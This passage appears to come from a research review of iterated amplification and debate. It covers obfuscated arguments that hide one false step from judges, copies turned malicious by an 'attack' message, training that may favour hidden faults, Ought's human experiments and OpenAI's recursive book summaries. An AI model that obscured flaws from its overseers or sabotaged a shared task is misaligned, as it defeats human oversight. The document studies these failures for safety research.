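$H$ could test that with questions whose answers are already known. The same post proposes something similar for debate, in which one debater invents a related problem with a secret solution, called a trapdoor, and gives the problem to a fresh copy of the opponent. In the cooperative tree, $H$ could multiply 89 by 97 to get 8,633 and ask a copy whether that number has a divisor between 82 and 91. The right answer is "yes". A copy that can only guess will say "no, 90% sure", and $H$ will learn how little to trust its other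 answers.

The trick requires creating a problem and its solution together. This is easy for factoring, because multiplying is easy. It can be impossible for puzzles based on a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input in a way that nobody knows how to reverse. If the puzzle is to find an input that produces one prescribed output, creating a solved example is as hard as solving the puzzle. But one can pick an input and compute its output if the output may vary between puzzles.

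The invented problems must also be as hard as the real ones. A reader of the post objected that a debater could answer "I don't know" to the invented problem. The reply was that this would count against the debater only if there were an argument that the two problems are similarly difficult, and that nobody knew how to make such an argument precise in a useful way. A cooperative copy has no reason to treat the two kinds of question differently, but $H$ could still invent problems that are easier than the real ones and so trust the copies too much.

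In a progress update on its debate work, Anthropic (2023) describes a related idea, in which the judge may leave a whole debate undecided if neither side presents a complete and convincing argument. The judge then doesn't have to rule based on an obfuscated argument. The equivalent in amplification would be a tree that returns no answer. The model would learn nothing from that tree, which is better than learning, wrongly, that 10,403 is prime.

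### Opinions on amplification, and a post that never came

Rohin Shah (2021), in *Complex and subtly incorrect arguments as an obstacle to debate*, agreed that the problem affects amplification too, because if the chosen decomposition happens to be obfuscated, the process will reach the wrong answer. This happens with 10,403, where nobody intends to deceive. Shah wasn't sure that it would be a problem in practice. He thought that whatever techniques people use to make models robust might deal with it, but he said he was very confused about how the two interact and wanted to see more work on it.

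Barnes called the evidence for obfuscated arguments "really not very solid" in her conversation with Filan. She and Christiano had looked over the arguments, convinced themselves that the limitation was real and moved on. She hoped somebody would test whether people can tell obfuscated decompositions from honest ones. She also warned that a study in which people failed to produce convincing obfuscated arguments might not prove much, because people don't normally think that way and a trained model could become very good at producing them.

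In the comments on the debate post, Barnes said she planned to publish a post on amplification soon. Another reader later couldn't find it and asked whether it was still a draft. She does not seem to have published it.

The closest thing to it is a short reply by Christiano to a reader of his older articles, who asked in 2021, *Is Iterated Amplification still a current alignment paradigm that's being pursued?* Christiano answered that he still considered amplification a plausible way to train models with superhuman abilities, though nobody had fully worked it out. He said that the limits on the size of usable trees are basically the same as those Barnes had explored for debate. A tree can still be arbitrarily large relative to the person who oversees it, but it seemed to him that the models' capability now limits its size.

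According to Christiano, these problems led to another proposal, imitative generalization. The idea is to search for a description of what can be learned from the training data that people can read and judge, so that a model's intuitive judgments no longer have to be justified one at a time. He added that the proposal doesn't handle every case either. Barnes had already told Filan that nobody had a version of it that seemed likely to work.

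## A false claim split into parts that each look true

Besides the example with prime factors, Barnes and Christiano give a construction in formal logic that works for any subject. It splits a false claim into as many parts as the arguer likes, exactly one of which is false. Someone who can't answer a series of side questions can only guess which part is false.

### One false part among four

Suppose that an arguer has to defend a claim $F$, which is false. The arguer picks another claim, $A$, that is as likely to be true as false as far as anybody can tell, and asserts two things:

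- (1) $A$
- (2) $A \Rightarrow F$

The arrow means "if ... then". In logic, such a conditional is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Together, (1) and (2) imply $F$, so the split is valid. But $F$ is false, so (2) is false if $A$ is true, and (1) is false if $A$ is false. Exactly one of the two is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

The arguer can then support each of these claims with two more, using a new even-odds claim each time, $B$ for (1) and $C$ for (2):

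- (1.1) $B \Rightarrow A$
- (1.2) $(B \Rightarrow A) \Rightarrow A$
- (2.1) $C \Rightarrow (A \Rightarrow F)$
- (2.2) $(C \Rightarrow (A \Rightarrow F)) \Rightarrow (A \Rightarrow F)$

With $F$ false throughout, the truth values are as follows.

| Case | (1.1) | (1.2) | (2.1) | (2.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ true, $C$ true | true | true | **false** | true |
| $A$ true, $C$ false | true | true | true | **false** |
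| $A$ false, $B$ true | **false** | true | true | true |
| $A$ false, $B$ false | true | **false** | true | true |

Each case has a probability of one in four, so each of the four claims is 75% likely to be true.

Each further level applies the same recipe, replacing a claim $Q$ with $P \Rightarrow Q$ and $(P \Rightarrow Q) \Rightarrow Q$, where $P$ is a new claim. If $Q$ is true, both replacements are true, because a conditional with a true second part is true. If $Q$ is false, exactly one replacement is false, and the truth value of $P$ determines which one. After $d$ levels the tree has $2^d$ leaves, of which one is false, and any given leaf is true with probability $1 - 2^{-d}$.

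The clumsy form of these claims is necessary. If the arguer supported $A$ with the more natural pair $B$ and $B \Rightarrow A$, even a true $A$ could rest on a false $B$, and false leaves would multiply. The expected share of false leaves after $d$ levels, $f_d$, would follow $f_{d+1} = (1+f_d)/4$, which converges to one third, so a judge would find a false leaf within a few checks.

### What spot checks can find

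With twenty levels, the tree has $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ leaves. A judge who checks 1,000 of them at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding the false one, and would need 524,288 checks for a 50% chance. If the judge considered $F$ 50% likely beforehand, finding no false leaf in 1,000 checks should raise that to only about 50.02%, because a false $F$ would pass the same test 99.9% of the time.

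Expanding the whole tree would settle whether the claim is true, but it takes $q^d$ queries if each node has $q$ subproblems and the tree has $d$ levels (*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, 2026).

Somebody who could settle the side questions would need only twenty steps. If $A$ is true, the flaw lies under (2), and whether $C$ is true determines which half of (2) to search, and so on down. The construction therefore works only on people and models who can't answer these questions. (It also means that the 0.1% assumes checks that reveal nothing beyond the one leaf. A judge who verified a leaf by finding out whether $A$ is true would learn which half of the tree contains the flaw.)

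An argument can be just as large and much easier to test. Suppose that a survey of 1,048,576 households records that 60% own a bicycle, and somebody concludes that most households own one. For that conclusion to be false, at least a tenth of the entries must be wrong. A judge who rechecks 44 random households then has a 99% chance of hitting a wrong entry, and 44 would also be enough for a survey a hundred times as large. The number of checks depends on how many leaves have to be wrong before the conclusion is:

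| Wrong leaves needed to make the conclusion false | Random checks for a 99% chance of hitting one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,048,576 | about 1,038,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 4,600 |
| 1 in 100 | about 460 |
| 1 in 10 | 44 |

Barnes and Christiano infer that one can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a search to find a single flaw, or robust enough to stay correct unless it has many flaws. Theorists have since formalized this robustness as a condition called stability. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument. They give no count to support this, but cases are easy to think of, such as a plan to launch a rocket, which can fail because of one wrong part.

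### Bad luck in choosing subquestions

In amplification, nobody defends $F$, and no cooperative person would write $(B \Rightarrow A) \Rightarrow A$. But ordinary questions can have the same structure, particularly questions about whether there is an exception anywhere. Suppose a developer asks whether a large program is free of security holes, and the tree gives each function to a different copy. If the only hole is inside one function, every "no hole here" is true except one, as with the intervals in the factoring example. If the hole comes from the way two functions interact, every leaf may be true, and the mistake is concluding from them that the whole program has no holes.

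So a tree can take this form even if everyone is honest and careful. Luck matters when $H$ can split a question in several ways but can't tell which one leads to subquestions the copies can answer.

There is evidence that language models lose accuracy by splitting questions poorly. In *Think Big, Search Small*, Cai, Zhao and Li (2026) built a search system in which a main model splits a question and sends the parts to helpers. Each helper sees only its own part, searches documents for an answer, and returns a short report. A separate, fixed model writes the final answer from the reports. The researchers varied the size of either the main model or the helpers on five sets of questions that require several facts. Scaling up the main model raised exact-match accuracy by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 for scaling up the helpers. They conclude that decomposition is the bottleneck.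 However, the main model also reads the reports and decides when to stop searching, so a larger one may have gained some of the 11 points by doing those jobs better.

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026), which classifies the ways AI agents fail at long tasks, describes agents that understand a goal but split it into steps that are wrong, incomplete or badly ordered. As plans get deeper and more branched, agents that don't check their plans increasingly commit to "locally plausible but globally harmful sub-plans". This closely resembles a cooperative tree with a faulty split.

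Neither work shows that the faults are hard to find. Cai and colleagues used questions with known answers, so they could easily recognise a wrong answer whatever its cause. An obviously poor split would lower their scores as much as an obfuscated one.

Errors caused by bad luck should also vary between attempts. If $H$ splits the question again in a different way and gets a different answer, $H$ learns that at least one of the trees is faulty. This check fails when there is one obvious way to split a question, because copies of the same person will keep choosing it.

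### Selection for answers that look good

In the 2018 experiments, a fixed program did the splitting. A developer who wanted a model to propose the splits would need a way to score them, and one option is to have a person judge how good the final answer looks. The person can only mark down faults they notice in the tree, so training would remove those and leave the hidden ones.

Training could also make hidden faults more common, if trees that contain them tend to give more decisive answers than sound trees do. As an invented example, suppose that 910 trees pass a person's review and 10 of them have a hidden fault, so the odds of a hidden fault are 1 to 90. If each round of training multiplies those odds by 1.5, because the faulty trees' answers look slightly better, then after twelve rounds the odds are about 1.4 to 1, and most of the trees are faulty. This could happen even if the model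 doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

Developers already train models to split tasks for copies of themselves. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, train a single model to split a task, do the parts and judge the results. They point out that rewarding each copy for completing its subtask is "silent about decomposition", because it doesn't measure whether the subtask was worth setting. They therefore add a reward for each delegation, which is zero if the whole task fails and otherwise equals the share of the task tree's leaves below that delegation.

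The model judges a copy's work by a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that it must write before the copy starts. Lyu and colleagues have an outside checker assess several attempts at the same subtask, and the model learns to write rubrics that rank successful attempts above failed ones. They chose not to train the rubrics on success in the overall task because the same network writes the criteria and does the work, so the two abilities could adapt to each other until the scores rose without real improvement.

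This reasoning supports the worry about selection, but it is an argument for a particular design and doesn't measure how often hidden faults arise. The setting also differs from amplification because the environment checks whether the whole task succeeded, so a split that leads to failure gets no reward, however sensible it looks. When amplification is applied to a question beyond human scale, a split with a hidden fault can get as much reward as a sound one. It is still a conjecture that training would produce obfuscated decompositions in that case.

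### A copy that fails, or turns against the others

In a tree that needs every leaf to be right, one wrong copy is enough to make the tree fail. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) points out that splitting a task into $s$ calls creates $s$ possible points of failure. If each copy independently gets one answer in a million wrong, a tree with 1,048,576 leaves contains at least one error about 65% of the time. At one wrong answer in a billion, that falls to about 0.1%.

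Christiano uses similar rates in *Universality and Security Amplification* to distinguish two dangers. He expects many copies of himself to cooperate honestly, but on one day in a million a copy might feel an irresistible urge to destroy everything. Combining several copies could plausibly reduce that to one day in a billion, since more than one is unlikely to have the urge at the same time. He calls this reliability amplification. It doesn't help against a message that would make every copy that read it behave badly, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the project. He calls such a message an attack.

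A copy that has turned malicious can do more damage than one that is merely wrong, because it can give answers that the other copies are unlikely to question. William Saunders notes in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* that it can also try to pass the attack on. The first copy might turn malicious by chance, or because somebody included an attack in the original question.

Language models clearly make ordinary errors, but the existence of an attack that works on every copy is a conjecture, at least when the copies are of a careful person. Christiano says he would be surprised if a search through 100 million random messages found such an attack.

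### Security amplification

In 2016, Christiano proposed a defence in which each copy reads very little. The general aim, which he calls security amplification, is to combine copies into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them. His procedure for this is meta-execution, in which no copy has to read the whole input. For example, a copy that has to interpret a sentence receives references to other copies instead of the sentence itself. Each of those copies has seen one word and can answer questions about it.

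The argument that this should help relies on a measure of message complexity. Let $k_0$ be the complexity below which people can't split a question any further, and let $k_A$ be the complexity of the simplest attack on one person. If $k_0 < k_A$, a group can split every message into pieces simpler than $k_A$, so no member reads anything complex enough to contain an attack. An attack on the group must then be more complex than the simplest attack on one member. A group made of such groups would be even harder to attack, and Christiano hopes that repeating the process would eventually make every attack infeasible.

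His tentative measure is $k(Q) = -\log \mu(Q)$, where $\mu(Q)$ is the probability that he would arrive at the question $Q$ if he picked one at random. In half of the cases, he imagines picking some other question and then one of the $N$ subquestions that come up in answering it. A subquestion such as "When did [a] happen?" could come from "Was [a] a cause of the Great Depression?" or from "Was [a] a consequence of the Spanish flu?". Its probability includes a share from each of the questions $Q_i$ that could lead to it:

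$$\mu(Q') > \frac{1}{2N}\sum_i \mu(Q_i)$$

The subquestion $Q'$ is simpler than its parent question as long as the parent accounts for at most $1/(2N)$ of the sum. With 16 subquestions per question, the limit is 1/32, so each subquestion must leave out about five bits of information about its parent, enough that whoever receives it has little chance of guessing the parent.

Christiano is unsure how much a copy could safely read. He feels fairly safe relying on $10^8$ random messages not containing an attack and unsafe at $10^{30}$, but doesn't know where in between the danger starts. He thinks people could test the lower figure directly. One person who writes a message every thirty seconds produces about 200,000 a year, ten people produce two million, and a little deliberate searching might find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling. Saunders calculates that $10^8$ possible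 inputs correspond to about 10 words of typical English, and $10^{30}$ to about 38. He adds that with a finite set of inputs, one could record what a person does with each of them and replace the person with a lookup table.

### Objections to security amplification

People can do things that they can't break into steps. Wei Dai, a regular critic of the scheme, gave the example of translation. Someone who learned from many examples to translate English into French can use that skill only by reading the sentence, and meta-execution doesn't let anyone read the whole sentence. Christiano accepts that translation quality would fall, and that after enough rounds the system might not know French and could only recommend a dictionary. He hopes that it could still learn to consult outside sources safely, including human translators. That depends on whether enough copies of a person this limited could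 still solve arbitrarily hard problems, which he treats as an open question.

For Saunders, much of the appeal of amplification was that a model would learn to reason from people, with their common sense and unspoken knowledge. If each person reads only a few words, people first have to work out how to reason explicitly, and the model learns from that instead. He became more nervous about whether the approach would work once he understood that Christiano favoured narrow inputs.

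A group can also misbehave when every member is honest. Christiano imagines a tree that asks "What does the user want?" and then "What behavior is best according to those values?". Both questions sound innocent, but the answer to the first only approximates the user's values, and the second asks for whatever scores highest on that approximation, even if the user would object to it. This can happen without any copy reading an attack or making a mistake in its own piece of work. Christiano says that whoever splits the questions would have to understand which kinds of optimization are dangerous, so being sensible isn't enough. Security amplification does nothing to detect this kind of faulty decomposition.

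The theory behind the proposal is also unfinished. Christiano says his measure of complexity can't be the right one, but he expects that it can be improved. In a note he later added to the 2016 proposal, he says meta-execution can't work on its own, though he still finds the basic approach plausible. The procedure would remove only weaknesses that come from the human overseer, and training could introduce others into the model.

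The narrow view also makes it harder to avoid faults like the lost express service in the holiday example. Telling a copy the reason for its question helps it notice what matters. But it also makes the question above easier to guess, and Christiano's security argument depends on the copy being unable to guess it.

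## Ought's experiments with people who saw only one step

Ought ran experiments in which people took the place of the copies in a tree. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) describes the one with the clearest results. Participants judged short arguments about film reviews. For each judgment, a participant saw only one step of the argument, without the review or the other steps.

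### How the experiment worked

An Ought employee, acting as the expert, read a randomly chosen Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive view of gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true, or at least 90% sure that it was false. The expert then argued for the claim with a few subclaims, each supported by quotes from the review. Experts did this for false claims too, so those arguments were adversarial. Another expert who had read the review added rebuttals, using only quotes from the review.

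Some participants saw the main claim with its subclaims and the rebuttal quotes. They had to assume that the subclaims were true and estimate how likely the main claim was to be true. Others saw one subclaim with its quotes and rebuttals and estimated how likely that subclaim was to be true. In most versions of debate, by contrast, the judge sees the whole exchange.

Ought accepted a claim only if every step in its argument passed. At least four people judged each step, and a step passed if a chosen percentile of their estimates was above a threshold. If the percentile is 25 and the threshold 50%, for example, a step passes when roughly three quarters of its judges rate it above 50%.

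Ought analysed 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Each had three versions: the claim alone, the claim with quotes, and the full version with subclaims. The full versions had 207 steps in total, about four per argument. Ought collected 2,722 judgments across the three versions but doesn't report the number of participants.

### How many true and false claims passed

Participants who saw only the claims did no better than chance, with a median estimate of 50% for true and false claims alike. Any success with the full arguments must therefore have come from the evidence. Results with the full arguments depended heavily on how Ought combined the judgments.

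| Rule for passing a step | True claims accepted (of 24) | False claims accepted (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile above 23% | 10 | 1 |
| 25th percentile above 50% | 12 | 8 or 9 |
| Median above 75% | 6 | 4 |

(The counts in the last two rows follow from the precision and recall that Ought reports. In the middle row they imply eight accepted false claims, but Ought's discussion lists nine.)

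The rule in the top row judges 34 of the 49 claims correctly, compared with 25 if every claim were rejected. It is close to rejecting an argument whenever one judge strongly doubts one step, so a lone sceptic's doubt was useful evidence that a majority vote would have overruled. However, Ought chose this rule after seeing the data, and few other combinations of percentile and threshold did as well. Judges' estimates for the same step varied widely, and for most steps the average was above 50%, even when the expert considered the claim false.

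The full arguments also did not clearly do better than the version without subclaims, which accepted 9 of 25 true claims and 2 of 26 false ones with a rule fitted in the same way. So the experiment gives no good evidence that splitting an argument further helps.

Under the middle rule, half of the true claims passed. If every step of a sound argument has the same chance $p$ of passing, independently of the others, then $p^{4.2} = 0.5$, which gives a rough estimate for $p$ of 0.85. At that rate, a sound argument with 30 steps would pass less than 1% of the time. Ought hoped eventually to use deeper trees to judge claims about whole collections of books, which would require much more reliable judgments of single steps.

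### A claim about a film that China banned

One of the false claims that passed was that the reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world although China had banned the film. In simplified form, the expert supported it with four subclaims:

1. The reviewer emphasizes the film's political statements about Chinese history.
2. The reviewer emphasizes the film's criticism of Chinese Communism.
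3. The reviewer describes how politically charged the film's reception was.
4. The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

A participant at the top step saw the claim, these four sentences and the rebuttal quotes. They knew that the film was political and that the reviewer was pleased about its spread, from which the claim seems to follow. But the reviewer was pleased that people could see the film's artistic treatment of history. The review expresses no pleasure at the spread of the film's politics, and the participant could not look this up.

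A participant who judged the fourth subclaim saw quotes about the reviewer's excitement. They could correctly confirm that the reviewer was excited, but they could not know that the main claim depended on what the excitement was about. Similarly, the person who checked the passport office's web page reported the standard waiting time without knowing that the date mattered.

The expert who wrote the rebuttals had read everything and could see the mistake, but no quote from the review states that the reviewer did *not* praise something. Ought suggested letting rebuttals include claims and explanations as well as quotes, but had not tested this.

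A careful participant who saw only the top step could have noticed that none of the four subclaims connects the reviewer's excitement to the politics. Ought blames judges who overlooked missing evidence for eight of the nine accepted false claims, and overly complex steps for eight of the nine too (most arguments had both problems). Judges with better training or smaller steps might have caught many of these errors.

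### Evidence that doesn't fit into a quote

Another false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes describe the activists as "rich kids" and "slumming brats". In the review, these words refer to immature adults, as various details make clear, such as one of them having finished college. These details are scattered through a review that may run to 5,000 characters, but a judge saw only about 200 characters of rebuttal. A judge could carefully read everything they were shown and still reasonably accept the claim, because noticing the error requires having seen the whole review.

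Ought describes the general pattern with probabilities. A quote $q$ makes a false claim $S$ look likely, but the full text $t$ explains the quote away:

$$P(S \mid q) > 0.6 \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(S \mid q, t) < 0.1$$

True claims had the same problem. One review praises a film by listing the small cruelties that its main character, Ruth, puts up with until she snaps. The paragraph as a whole is favourable, but no single sentence conveys much about the film's quality. Ought cites ambiguous or indirect evidence as a reason for six of the twelve rejections of true claims under the middle rule. Mistakes by the experts, such as unclear claims or badly chosen quotes, contributed to eight.

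### Why the arguments were so short

Ought had already tried larger trees. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes experiments in which a judge chose between two answers to a question about a music review, one from an honest expert and the other from a malicious one. Both experts could read the whole review, but the judge could read at most 650 characters. The judge could ask the experts up to six questions. Each question started a new game, in which another judge chose between two new answers.

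One of these trees ran for more than two months without producing an answer. It had 42 subquestions, and 22 people had worked on 195 assignments. Ought then let the two experts agree to explore a single branch, much as in debate. It also began giving the same subtask to several people, because the malicious expert sometimes won when someone misread a question or a text. Ought concluded that it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably and planned to start again with single-layer trees. In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah called the work distinct progress but too exploratory for any big conclusions.

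In January 2020, Ought therefore retreated to short arguments that people could finish. Because participants judged every step, the experiment corresponds to a full expansion of a very small tree. It can show that false claims sometimes survive even when several people check every step, but it provides little evidence about obfuscated decompositions, which have too many steps to check. Ought acknowledges other weaknesses. The experts chose claims that suited a tree of this depth, and there were so few participants that many judged several steps of the same argument. Ought asked them whether earlier steps had influenced them and discarded their judgments if so.

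### Programming in ten-minute turns

Ought's earliest experiment of this kind involved programming. Ought (2018) wanted to find out how people split up work when no software forces them to use a tree of questions. Goldhaber and Evans describe the result in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*. Between September and November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website with mathematical problems that people solve by writing code. Each player had ten minutes to read the puzzle, the notes and the code, and to make some progress before the next player took over. The original idea came from Buck Shlegeris.

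Working alone, one of these players would have taken 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. The players started 40 puzzles and solved four, after 48 hours of work in total. They took about 290 turns, or seven per puzzle, and only 25 puzzles had chains of more than five people. Goldhaber and Evans conclude that relay with inexperienced players is probably less efficient than working alone, but they didn't run a rigorous comparison, and they think players might improve with practice.

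The longest chain had 41 players. They had to count pandigital step numbers, which contain all ten digits and in which neighbouring digits differ by one. The program kept a record of the digits in each number, but one line failed to record the first digit. This bug probably contributed to the failure, and it was still there when the last player finished. Finding it required understanding both what the program was supposed to count and how the code counted it, and ten minutes was not long enough for that.

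The players mainly lost track of what earlier players had tried and why. One of them later described opening a ten-page document without a clear next step and spending the whole turn reading it. The same player made the most progress when someone had left a job that didn't require knowing the whole puzzle, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. To save reading time, players labelled their notes so that others could skip parts, and some spent their turn tidying the document.

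A Project Euler puzzle has one correct answer, which the website checks automatically. The bug could waste people's time, but the website would reject the wrong count. Amplification has no such check, so a model would learn the wrong count.

### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that anybody who has worked at a company could have predicted the relay result. He calls HCH the "infinite bureaucracy" and points out that most real bureaucrats are decent people who are trying to help. He thinks bureaucracies fail anyway because it is hard to coordinate people and pass information between them. His example is a lawyer and a business owner writing a contract together. The lawyer doesn't know exactly what the owner wants, and the owner doesn't know the law, so an owner who was also an expert in contracts would usually write a better one. For centuries,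 people have had strong financial reasons to solve this problem, but they still have no good general solution.

Wentworth accepts that people can split some problems well, with production lines as an obvious example. But an alignment scheme based on decomposition has to split nearly every problem at every level, so a single subproblem that people can't split is enough to spoil the result. He called his post a deliberately one-sided rant and said that his considered opinions were usually kinder.

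He also described how a tree of well-meaning people could go wrong. Somebody far down the tree ignores their question and reports that the person at the top urgently needs to know something. If the argument is compelling, the next person passes it on, whether or not it is correct. In an exponentially large tree this would happen many times, and the messages that reach the top would be the ones people feel most compelled to pass on. This resembles the attack that Christiano worries about in security amplification, but nobody has to turn malicious for it to happen.

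### Copies of one person and groups of strangers

Wei Dai, who is also sceptical of HCH, thought Wentworth was too confident. Economists mostly explain organisations' inefficiencies by their members' differing interests. Copies of one person want the same thing, and HCH has unlimited free labour, so many of the usual problems might disappear. Wentworth answered that he had worked at startups of about twenty people where nobody tried to claim undue credit, but they still had plenty of coordination problems.

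Another participant supported him with an example from a shared house during the pandemic. The housemates trusted one another to report their contacts honestly, yet they spent hours each week negotiating rules. Most of the negotiating stopped after they agreed that each person would pay the house a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus. They had agreed on the goal all along but lacked an easy way to tell one another what a visit or a meal was worth.

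The relay is better evidence on this question than a government department would be, because its players had no obvious reason to compete with one another. They all wanted to solve the puzzle, and the bug survived anyway. Using the same person throughout would not have made up for the missing context. The player who described the ten-page document compared the experience to returning to your own project after a break without having taken the right notes.

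Shah defended HCH on different grounds. He had predicted the outcome of the relay before anyone played it. He had estimated that one Project Euler puzzle would take a relay more than 250 hours, or 1,500 people with ten minutes each, because explaining things is difficult even between two copies of the same person. He thought 45-minute puzzles would be more manageable. He still expects a tree of copies to do better than a human organisation. The copies would not have office politics, and because they are all the same model, a developer would have to teach them a good procedure for cooperating only once, whereas a company has to train each employee separately.

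Wentworth accepted the point about procedures but said that if it was so important, testing it on people should be a high priority. He thought that a small team of copies of himself would do far better than he could alone. Neither the relay nor the film-review experiment tested what Shah had in mind, because the participants were different people who had little time to practise a common method. Ought had hoped that good strategies would emerge as people played its question-and-answer games, but most of the strategies participants found were too specific to the rules and to music reviews.

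### Later experiments

Goldhaber and Evans say in their write-up of the relay that they decided not to continue with it for the time being. When a reader asked what the result meant, Goldhaber, who led the project, replied that it supported few conclusions about factored cognition as a whole. The puzzles, the teams or the software could each have caused the poor results.

Evans (2020) announced the film-review results on LessWrong, an online forum, in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. Dai asked in a comment whether this was the last update, since Ought had talked about further experiments, and nobody replied. Ought's project page lists no later experiment with human participants. The newer entries, from 2022, are a tutorial and a programming tool for splitting tasks among language models.

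## Book summaries built from summaries of parts

In Ought's experiments, people did the work at every node. OpenAI tried a similar tree with a language model at the nodes, and people taught the model and judged its summaries. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. The model summarises short passages, then summarises those summaries, and continues until one summary covers the book.

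Wu and colleagues, who included Christiano, describe this method as a form of iterated amplification with a fixed decomposition. A program splits every book by the same rule, so neither a person nor a model chooses the subquestions. They also left out distillation, so the model works through every passage each time it summarizes a book.

Books are split into parts to reduce the time people spend giving feedback. A person needed more than 12 hours to read a book and over an hour to write a summary, more than 50 times as long as a single small summarising task.

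### From 200 passages to one summary

The program cuts a book into passages of about 600 tokens (words or parts of words), preferably at section or paragraph breaks. An average book has about 200 passages, and summarising one passage is a leaf task. The model writes at most 128 tokens per passage. The program then joins these summaries in groups of 10 to 13 and the model summarises each group, which leaves about 20 summaries. Further up, the program joins up to eight summaries at a time. Most trees have three levels above the leaves.

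In total, about 120,000 tokens shrink to at most 384, so the model has to leave out nearly everything. To help it follow the story, the program also gives it as many earlier summaries from the same level as fit into the 2,048 tokens that GPT-3 could process at once. The model has information about earlier events only if the summaries mention them.

### What the judges compared

People first wrote example summaries for the model to imitate. They then chose the better summary from pairs the model had written, considering whether each covered the important points, was accurate and made sense. The researchers trained a second model to predict these choices and used its predictions as the reward to train the first model further.

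Above the leaves, the judges compared each summary with the lower-level summaries the model had received, not with the book. Each node was a separate task and no reward passed between nodes, so the model's reward for a leaf did not fall if an omission there ruined the summary of the whole book.

Wu and colleagues found another rule appealing, under which judges would rate a summary against the corresponding part of the book and use the lower summaries only as an aid. Judges could then have consulted the book whenever the summaries were confusing. The researchers decided against it because GPT-3 could read so little text at once, and because the rule would have complicated the software and the judges' work.

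### Ratings for whole books

For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, which were too recent to be in the model's training data. Each person wrote a summary and rated the other's and the model's summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6, about the average for a human-written summary according to OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), and over 15% got a 5. On average, the model's summaries were still significantly worse than the human ones.

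The ratings for whole books were significantly lower than those for any of the separate tasks in the tree. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate from level to level. Another reason may be that the people who rated whole books had read them, so they could notice omissions that the judges of a single node, who saw only that node's input, could not.

Another model answered questions about the books from the summaries alone, and the researchers scored how closely its wording matched the reference answers. It scored 21.0 with the summaries one level below the root and 18.5 with the final summary, so one more level of summarizing can lose information. Some loss was inevitable because the final summary is shorter.

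More training at the upper levels did not help. A model trained only on the first 10 to 13 passages of each book, and on the summary that joins them, did about as well as one trained on whole trees. The last model trained on whole trees was noticeably worse than its predecessor. The researchers couldn't say why, but they observed that judges agreed with one another less when the summaries they worked from were incoherent.

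### A captain, a clock and a missing sentence

The characteristic fault of this system is omission. When the model drops a detail near the bottom of the tree, the summaries above it don't show that the detail existed. For example, an invented novel with nine passages in three parts needs 13 summaries on three levels, and the table shows the seven that matter.

| Node | Input | Summary |
|---|---|---|
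| Passage 2 | A storm, a quarrel over rations, and one sentence in which the mate puts the ship's clock forward an hour | The ship survives a storm, and the crew quarrel over food. |
| Passage 5 | Captain Marsh has promised to wait for his shore party until six. The clock strikes six, and he sails. | Marsh sails without his shore party, and three men die. |
| Passage 8 | In court, Marsh swears that he waited until six. A lighthouse log shows that he left at five. | Marsh swears that he kept his promise, but a log shows that he left an hour early. The court convicts him. |
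| Part 1 | Summaries of passages 1 to 3 | Marsh takes an unhappy crew through a storm. |
| Part 2 | Summaries of passages 4 to 6 | Marsh abandons three men, who die. |
| Part 3 | Summaries of passages 7 to 9 | Marsh denies leaving early, but a log refutes him, and the court convicts him. |
| Whole book | Summaries of the three parts | Captain Marsh abandons three of his men, lies about it in court and is convicted. |

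Readers of the novel know that Marsh told the truth as he understood it. The summary of passage 2 reasonably leaves out the clock, since nothing in that passage suggests it will matter. The clock becomes important in passage 8, but by then the model sees only a summary about a storm and a quarrel. The person judging the top summary compares it with three inputs that are consistent with each other because the one fact that would have caused a conflict is missing.

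Training can even make this worse. Suppose the model happened to write in the top-level summary that the mate had tricked Marsh. The judge would have to mark this down as inaccurate because nothing in the three inputs supports it, so the reward would push the model away from the correct summary.

Wu and colleagues say that a person with access to the tree can often trace a fact in a summary back to the original text. This helps catch invented facts, because the person can start from a sentence in the summary and find that it has no source. It doesn't help catch omissions such as the missing clock, because the summary has no sentence about the clock to trace.

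Full expansion, which helped with the question about 10,403, doesn't help here either, because the tree is already fully expanded. Careful people following the same rules could write the same thirteen summaries. This isn't an obfuscated decomposition, since the model can do every task it receives, but completing all the tasks doesn't produce an understanding of the book.

A summary has to leave things out to be useful, and most omissions are harmless. But a detail's importance may become clear only much later, as in a mystery novel. A theme that runs through the whole book can also get lost. Wu and colleagues give the example of love or resentment that builds up through small signs, each too minor for a chapter summary. Even a detail with an 80% chance of surviving each step has only a 41% chance of surviving four. Something like this must have happened with Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised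 Land*, since one of the model's summaries never mentioned his presidency.

The model also made mistakes because it lacked context. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand. It is clear from the chapter that this is an invitation to dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal.

### Sending the question down the tree

The model can keep the right details at a leaf only if it has been told what they are for. Wu and colleagues added a question about the book to the prompt at every node and told the model to answer it or, failing that, to summarise the relevant information. They marked a sample of 100 questions themselves and judged that the resulting summaries answered 29 correctly, compared with 10 for ordinary summaries. Many questions in the dataset seemed to be about a different book. The method also takes a lot of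 computation, because each question requires a new run through the whole tree.

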